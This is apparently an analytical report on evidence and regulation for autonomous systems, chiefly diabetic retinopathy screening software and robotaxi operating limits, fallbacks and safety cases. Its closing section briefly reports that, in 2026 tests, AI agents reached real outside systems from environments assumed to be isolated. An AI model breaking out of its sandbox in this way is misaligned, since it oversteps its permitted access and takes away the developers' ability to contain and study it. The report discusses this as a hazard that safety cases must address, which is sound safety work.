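Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, which specialist readers graded as the reference standard. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software and the results.

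The analysis covered the 819 participants who had both a result from the software and a reference grade. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease in whom the software detected it, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software cleared, was 90.7%. The software could grade 96.1% of the participants who had a reference grade, and it detected the disease in all 16 participants with the most advanced form.

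The researchers' claim that the system "robustly exceeded" its goals is too strong for sensitivity. The goal was 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Some of the ten-point drop in the trial probably came from photographs taken by novices. But the drop overstates how much worse the software performed, because the trial also used a stricter reference. The experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's.

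Reaching 96.1% required more than one attempt for about 35% of participants and eye drops for 24%. Without the drops, the software could have graded only about 73%.

The software rejected the photographs of 33 people because of poor quality. Rejection protects patients only if an examination follows, and ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If those ten count as missed, the software detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic refers all 33 for an examination and they attend, the figure rises to 88%.

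### Intended use as an operating limit

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. This "intended use" is the medical counterpart of an operational design domain, because it restricts the system to patients like those in the trial. As a fail-safe, the system rejects poor photographs without giving an answer, and a person takes over.

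The comparison does not hold in several respects. The software enforces its limit on image quality, but staff have to check a patient's age and medical history, much as Tesla's drivers had to check the type of road. US doctors may also use an authorised device on patients outside its intended use. The authorised use specifies the patient and the user, but not the lighting in the room or the length of the queue.

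The fail-safe also differs from a robotaxi's. A clinic can repeat a photograph a minute later, whereas a robotaxi may have a fraction of a second to respond. But stopping a vehicle ends its own motion, while retinopathy continues to progress after the software rejects an image, and nobody at the clinic sees the harm if the patient never reaches a specialist.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a system developed by Google. Previously, nurses had assessed photographs of patients' eyes and sent them to an ophthalmologist for review, which could take weeks. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the images, so immediate and consistent results could improve screening.

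The system rejected about a fifth of the images. Many clinics could not darken the room enough, and nurses sometimes had to retake photographs that looked readable to them, though long queues left little time for this. The system also needed an internet connection, and when it was slow, everyone in the queue waited longer. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on a later Thai study, also describes slow internet, as well as problems with cameras and operators.

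Patients without a usable photograph were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost wages for someone with healthy eyes. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists and 4.5 million people with diabetes. If everyone with diabetes attended screening once a year and a fifth received no result, automatic referral would send each ophthalmologist about 600 extra patients a year. Referring all these patients as a precaution could therefore overload specialists, just as Waymo's requests for remote assistance can overload the people who answer them.

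The rejection of a fifth of images cannot be compared directly with the 4% of participants in the IDx-DR trial, who were counted only if their photographs still failed after repeated attempts and eye drops. If each patient has one photograph per eye, rejecting a fifth of images could mean that 20% to 40% of patients had at least one rejected. The trial's operators also often failed to get usable photographs at first, so much of the difference may come from having the time and eye drops for another attempt.

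According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients the journey but brought back some of the specialist work the software was meant to save.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a larger Thai study, followed 7,651 patients and reported much better figures, including 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test the software working alone. The study also referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy, so an accurate system can still create a heavy workload.

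### Seven algorithms on the same photographs

The difficulties in Thailand had more to do with the clinics than with the algorithm. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven screening algorithms directly on 311,604 stored images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were already in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval.

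Measured against the original human grades of the veterans' images, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%. Specialists then regraded a subset of the images. Measured against the specialists' grades, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82%. Two algorithms reached 93% but had lower specificity than the graders, and another roughly matched the graders on both measures. In the worst result, one algorithm missed about a quarter of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease.

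The test was harsh in two ways. It used stored images, so the algorithms could not prompt an operator to retake a poor one. The veterans' service also refers patients with even mild retinopathy, whereas many systems are designed to detect moderate or more severe disease. But three of the algorithms still did significantly worse than the human graders when the researchers looked only at moderate or more severe disease.

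Only five of the 23 companies invited took part, on condition that the results did not identify them. IDx was not among them, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about IDx-DR. Companies that expected a poor result had good reason to decline, so the systems on the market may have been worse overall than the seven tested.

Human graders found 16.2% of screenings unreadable in Seattle but only 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely used eye drops, had extensive training and retook poor photographs.

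### The same accuracy in a healthier population

Even if an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, its results mean something different when the disease becomes less common. Let p be the share of patients with the disease. The share of positive results that are correct is then

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The table applies the IDx-DR trial's figures to 10,000 patients.

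| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct positives | 1,744 | 436 |
| Missed cases | 256 | 64 |
| False positives | 744 | 884 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 70% | 33% |
| Share of negatives that are correct | 96.6% | 99.3% |

When 20% of the people screened have the disease, seven in ten referred patients have it. If prevalence falls to 5%, two in three referred patients do not have it, even though the software is just as accurate. Prevalence in the trial was close to 20% among the 500 participants recruited without a search for high-risk patients, 97 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. In a clinic that screens the same people every year, prevalence will fall towards 5%, because the system is not intended for patients who have already been diagnosed.

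The veterans' data are weaker evidence of this effect than they seem. Between 25% and 39% of positives were correct in Atlanta, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle, and Lee and colleagues suggest that retinopathy was less common in Atlanta, at 15% against 30%. But the 15% and 30% include unreadable photographs, which the study counted as positives. Graders found retinopathy in about 12% of screenings in Atlanta and 14% in Seattle, so most of the gap between 15% and 30% came from image quality.

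In practice, sensitivity also changes, because mild disease is harder to detect. In a population with fewer advanced cases, the test may therefore be less sensitive and produce more false alarms.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The largest recent comparison is by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screenings from north-east London, where staff routinely use eye drops. Unlike the American study, this one named the products.

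Positive results in the table below include reports that the images could not be assessed. The last column is calculated from the published rates and covers about 5,600 screenings whose images human graders had found unreadable.

| System | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | Specificity | Unreadable screenings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 96% |
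| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 56% |

England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Six systems met the sensitivity standard, but only Remidio met both. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to select images for human graders, so a false positive would take a few minutes of a grader's time instead of sending a patient to hospital. They estimate that this could cut human grading by 26% to 77%, depending on the system.

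The last column is less reassuring, because MONA returned a negative result for almost two-thirds of the screenings that people could not read. Some of those results may have been right, since software can detect patterns that people miss, but nobody could confirm them from the photographs. This resembles the track circuit failure at Fort Totten, where a fail-safe did not operate because a bad signal passed as a good one. Several systems also missed more disease in patients aged 75 or over, whose cataracts and small pupils make photography difficult.

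For serious disease, the gap seems to have narrowed. Every system in the English study detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, whereas one of the seven American algorithms detected only 74%. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies in the American study, three of which (the makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker) also took part in England. Better photographs probably explain some of the improvement. Of the 25 companies invited to the English study, 17 did not take part. The study also used stored images, so it did not test how the systems affect a clinic.

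Obtaining usable photographs is still a problem. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared the system with examinations by an ophthalmologist. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% among patients with readable photographs, but both sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers included patients with unreadable photographs or no photographs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Chinese evaluation in which only 40,665 of about 47,000 patients had gradable images.

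### Reaching patients who would not have had an examination

Comparing software with expert graders leaves out the many patients whom no expert examines. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned young people with diabetes to either autonomous screening during a diabetes appointment or a conventional referral. Everyone assigned to autonomous screening completed the examination, compared with 22% of those assigned to referral. In the autonomous screening group, 64% of those with abnormal results went on to see an eye specialist.

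Imperfect software can still help where few patients attend conventional eye examinations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If only 22% attend a conventional examination, even a perfect one would find only 44 of the 200. If all 1,000 have an autonomous screening with the sensitivity of IDx-DR, it would detect 174, and 112 of those would reach a specialist at the trial's follow-up rate. At the same rate, software with 51% sensitivity, the lowest in the veterans' comparison, would still get 65 to a specialist. The advantage is much smaller where most people already attend, and a false "not detected" result could persuade some patients to skip later examinations.

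Other studies found smaller gains. In a Rwandan trial, 51.5% of referred patients attended when they received the software's result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading. In one of the six studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months with the software, compared with 12% without it. Attendance does not by itself save sight, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence still concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

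### Monitoring after approval

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. The European Union also requires manufacturers to collect data on their devices in use and to update a safety report at least every two years for devices in the same risk class as the systems tested in London. Neither set of rules requires each clinic to measure how many cases the software misses among its own patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) warns that FDA clearance does not ensure a system is ready for deployment.

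Incident reports are a poor way to detect missed disease, because a patient with a false negative result goes home apparently healthy. If the patient's sight deteriorates two years later, the patient and doctor may not connect it with the screening.

A clinic could instead have people regrade a random sample of negative results, as England does with 10% of the images its initial graders clear. In the example with 5% prevalence, the software misses 64 cases among 10,000 patients, and a 10% sample would contain about six of them. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the sample would contain about 12 missed cases. Chance alone could produce much of that difference in one year, so smaller clinics would have to pool their results.

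The share of photographs that the software rejects is much quicker to monitor. At a clinic that screens 100 people a week, a rise from 4% to 20% would be obvious within days, and staff could check the lighting, the camera and the supply of eye drops. But that share would not include unreadable photographs that the software had accepted.

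## What rules now demand of operating limits, fallbacks and evidence

No rule requires clinics to measure how many cases their screening software misses, but road regulators have begun writing duties on operating limits, fallbacks and monitoring into law, mostly in 2026. In all the regimes below, the company defines the operational design domain (ODD), but the regimes differ in who checks it.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the ODD |
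|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | In force since January 2021; covers speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023 | Type-approval authority, within road and speed limits set by the regulation |
| UN Regulation 185, for automated driving systems generally | Not yet in force | Type-approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | In force since September 2022 | National type-approval authority |
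| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; government plans the full scheme for the second half of 2027 | Transport secretary, who authorises use in stated places and circumstances |
| California's 2026 regulations | Approved on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in | DMV, which can also narrow it |
| China's standard GB 44721-2026 | Issued on 30 July 2026; applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 | Type-approval assessors |
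| US federal rules | In force | Nobody before release; NHTSA can investigate afterwards |

Under type approval, an authority assesses a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. The US instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal standards.

A UN forum adopted UN Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation enters into force six months later unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. It binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law.

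### Limits that the software must enforce

UN Regulation 157 sets the clearest operating limits. It allows a Level 3 lane-keeping system to be activated only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The roads at Williston and Delray Beach would not have qualified, but Regulation 157 does not apply to Autopilot, which is a Level 2 system.

China is considering a similar duty for all automated driving. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its compiler prepared with the help of language models, describes a draft revision of the road traffic law. Manufacturers would have to ensure that nobody can activate automated driving outside its design conditions. The draft, which the legislature published in August, treats a car with only driver assistance as an ordinary car, so it too leaves out cars like the Teslas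 whose drivers ignored the company's limits. Separate standards, including UN Regulation 171 and China's GB 47955-2026, cover Level 2 driver assistance.

A ban on activation is harder to enforce at temporary boundaries that no map shows. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the June draft of China's safety standard required the system to monitor continuously whether it was still within its ODD. Waymo's cars might have failed that requirement in the closed freeway lanes, but an assessor would have found this out only by staging realistic closures.

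California's rules deal with operating limits that turn out to be too wide. Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. After Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the department instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, area, hours, road types or weather conditions, or to put a test driver back in its cars. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it corrected the problem. Waymo's freeway ban in November was one such restriction.

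Targeted restrictions let a regulator act earlier because it no longer has to shut down the whole service. But they reduce exposure to a fault without correcting it. Halving Cruise's fleet left the same collision software in every remaining car, and one of them dragged a pedestrian that October.

### Where the vehicle must stop

Under UN Regulation 157, a system that needs the driver to take over must issue a request and wait at least ten seconds before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The regulation originally allowed the vehicle to stop gently in its lane with its hazard lights on. China's standard is stricter. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told Xinhua (2026) that a Level 3 vehicle must aim to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic, and a Level 4 vehicle in a safe area clear of traffic.

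The other rules are less specific about where the vehicle must end up. EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines the manoeuvre as one that minimises risk by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". Britain's Act requires a vehicle to act safely if its user fails to respond to a request to take over. California requires manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if the ADS cannot reach that condition. US federal standards contain no fallback requirement for an ADS.

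UN Regulation 185 specifies when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or what the end state must be, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that manufacturers did not have to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The forum amended the fallback requirements in June, so the final text may differ (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the reporting rules have not changed, a manufacturer might not have to report a car that stops in a fast lane, as Apollo Go's cars did in Wuhan.

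The first UN texts also did not address remote assistance and connectivity, among other subjects, according to a list on GlobalAutoRegs. In November 2026 the European Union and six countries, including China and the United States, proposed a second phase of work, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

China's standard deals more directly with the likely cause of the Wuhan outage. 凤凰网 reported that the June draft required a vehicle to control itself locally when communications were unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but does not give the wording. An assessor could test such a requirement with just one car, by cutting its connection on a fast road and seeing where it stopped. If lost connections caused the Wuhan outage, that test would have revealed the problem before passengers were on board.

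A test with one car would not have revealed the queue in San Francisco. Shanghai's new rules instead set staffing levels for test and demonstration vehicles, requiring one remote safety officer per car since 30 October 2026, or one for every three cars with approval. At the lower ratio, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area would have had 277 people to help them, rather than the few dozen Koopman estimated. Such staffing is expensive, and most of those people would have little to do on a normal evening.

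Shanghai also requires operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. Passengers in Wuhan waited up to two hours. If 100 cars stopped together, an operator would need close to 100 crews to meet the 15-minute deadline.

California's rules focus on emergency services. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo's hotline. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle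 regulations*. An order to leave cannot clear a street if the cars are unable to move, as when Waymo's cars got stuck around the Presidio three days later.

### What counts as evidence

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Fixed tests and an audit of the safety design | Reports of critical incidents |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety management system, safety case and tests | Monitoring and regular reports |
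| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety management system, scenario tests and validated simulation | Data from vehicles in use |
| Britain's Act | Proof that the vehicle meets official safety principles | Information for regulators; inspectors investigate incidents |
| California | 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles; safety case | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures and mileage |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Company assessment, review of safety documents and third-party tests | Safety management throughout the vehicle's life |
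| US federal rules | Manufacturer's own certification | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

UN Regulation 157 shows what a pass/fail requirement looks like. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a car at 60 km/h and a vehicle that enters its lane at 36 km/h, the limit is about 0.9 seconds, or a gap of six metres. The requirement also assumes that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for a short time beforehand.

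Anyone with a test track can check that result, and the manufacturer cannot dispute it. But a fixed test covers only the situations its designers foresaw. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, because it has to cover city streets as well as motorways. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel global text sets no single performance metric.

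The assessor's skill matters more when the rules are flexible about evidence. Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient assessment in one country can allow a vehicle onto the roads in many others. In the UN discussions, Britain's representative explained that the regulation's competence requirements apply to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that accept it.

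China has combined a review of the manufacturer's argument with tests by outside organisations. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists track, road and simulation tests. Companies that must meet the standard helped to draft it. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists 18 vehicle manufacturers and a Baidu subsidiary among the drafters. They have the necessary expertise, but also an interest in requirements that their vehicles can already meet.

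California's 50,000-mile requirement is useful mainly for checking that a company has some experience. A system that injured people ten times as often as the average driver would still have a 68% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone. Uber's fleet may have driven 560,000 miles on its Tempe loop before the fatal crash, 11 times the requirement. So nearly all the evidence about rare events has to come from the required safety case.

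EU Regulation 2022/1426 mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years, so manufacturers have to rely largely on simulation and argument. The regulation's recitals accordingly call for criteria to assess validation results from "virtual toolchains".

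Britain's safety principles must be written with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and China's benchmark is a competent and attentive driver. Both standards exclude drunk and distracted drivers, which answers Streetsblog USA's complaint about comparisons with the average driver. Careful drivers have no measured crash rate, so assessors will need modelled drivers like the one Waymo used after the Santa Monica collision. Assessors will also have to check the model's assumptions, such as the driver's starting speed.

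### What companies must report after release

California has improved the data most. Companies must now report mileage as well as crashes, even after they receive a deployment permit. This should make it possible to calculate crash rates for every company operating in the state, which IIHS could not do with federal reports. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and whether several stopped at once.

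But the definition of an immobilisation covers only a driverless vehicle that stops in an active lane and then needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for remote assistance and then drives on does not count. Nearly all of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the December blackout ended with the car driving on, so the company would have had to report at most about 64 of them.

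Reports of hard braking have a similar gap, because they are required only for vehicles on testing permits, which leaves out Waymo's commercial fleet. Companies must report an event if braking harder than 5 metres per second squared lasts at least half a second and cuts the vehicle's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph. These reports could help show whether robotaxis contribute to crashes in which other drivers hit them.

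Police in California can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says this power began on 1 July 2026. The State Assembly's paper gives 1 January, but the DMV had not yet adopted the rules then, so July is more plausible. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. Such a system would have brought Waymo's school bus violations to a regulator's attention within days, whereas NHTSA learned of the Atlanta violation from a media report.

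UN Regulation 185 will also require reports on unreasonable risks. Proposed guidance in another GlobalAutoRegs entry would tie some of these reports to problems that affect driving "within the declared ODD" (operational design domain). If a company declares closed lanes to be outside its ODD, a vehicle driving into one might not count as such a problem, although other reporting duties could still apply.

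Britain's Act makes it an offence for authorised companies and their operators to give false safety information or fail to disclose safety information that the law requires. An omission like the one in Cruise's reports on the dragging could therefore lead to prosecution in Britain once the scheme is running. US prosecutors reached a similar result under a general law against obstructing investigations, but not until a year after the crash.

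US federal regulators still act mainly after vehicles are released. Vehicle standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, so a manufacturer can certify a car without showing how it responds to a school bus or a flooded road. When Tesla launched its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified about 1,000 of the cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. The audit concerns whether the cars comply with vehicle standards, not how well they drive.

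The argument for this approach is that it lets useful technology reach the road quickly, and Waymo's safety record is evidence of the benefit. Recalls also produced most of the public detail about Waymo's defects. But recalls address defects that have already appeared in service. NHTSA may be moving towards earlier checks. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it submitted a paper to the UN working group with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones.

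### A safety case for one hazard

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. Koopman was its principal author. Under the standard, the developer makes claims about safety, gives reasons and evidence for each, and has an independent assessor examine the result. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. It also lists hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider, so a condition is less likely to go unexamined because nobody on the team thought of it.

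The following invented argument concerns a robotaxi that loses its connection and stops in a fast lane.

1. **Claim.** Fewer than one lost connection in 1,000 ends with the car stopped in a live lane.
2. **Reasoning.** The driving software runs on board. The route planner uses only roads with a lay-by or side street every 500 metres, so a disconnected car can drive to one.
3. **Evidence.** Testers cut the connection 3,000 times, on varied roads and in varied traffic, and the car left the live lane every time. This supports the claim with 95% confidence.
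4. **Assumptions.** Lost connections in service resemble those in the tests, and they affect one car at a time, so the lay-by is free.

UL 4600 links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a claim still holds. In this example, the indicator is the share of lost connections that end with the car stopped in a live lane. Suppose that the first 1,000 lost connections in service include one such stop. Together with the tests, that makes one failure in 4,000 trials. This rate is much better than the claimed one, but after one failure, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 4,740 trials. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim as it did at release, and the developer should collect more or keep the cars off fast roads until it has.

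Suppose a cloud service fails and 100 cars lose their connections at once. The first cars fill the lay-bys, and 60 stop in live lanes. This disproves the fourth step, and further tests with single cars cannot restore it. The developer needs a different argument, perhaps based on limiting how many cars may use each road or on letting disconnected cars continue to a depot.

### Whether a safety case can justify a decision already made

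Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the main criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. If a company has already announced a launch date, its staff have another reason to accept the argument that the system is safe.

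The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft already had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

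Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases and making them shorter and clearer. Defenders of safety cases add that companies decide to release products with or without one, and that a written argument gives outsiders specific assumptions to challenge. For example, if Boeing had set out its assumption about pilots' reactions to MCAS as a numbered step, a certification reviewer could have asked for the simulator trials behind it.

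That reply is persuasive only if someone outside the project can read the argument and refuse approval. Type-approval authorities and California's DMV have that power, but US federal law does not require a company to submit a safety case. It also helps if the developer sets its thresholds before release. In the lost-connection example, a company that had not set a threshold of one in 1,000 beforehand could look at the first failure and decide that one in 4,000 was good enough.

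### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to use safety cases too. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies the method to the training of its most advanced models, before release. A safety case for training has to include the claim that the model cannot affect the outside world while its developers are still finding out what it can do. In several tests during 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems from environments that their developers had assumed were isolated. Developers therefore have to test and keep monitoring the assumption that a model is isolated, as the robotaxi's developer has to do with lost connections.
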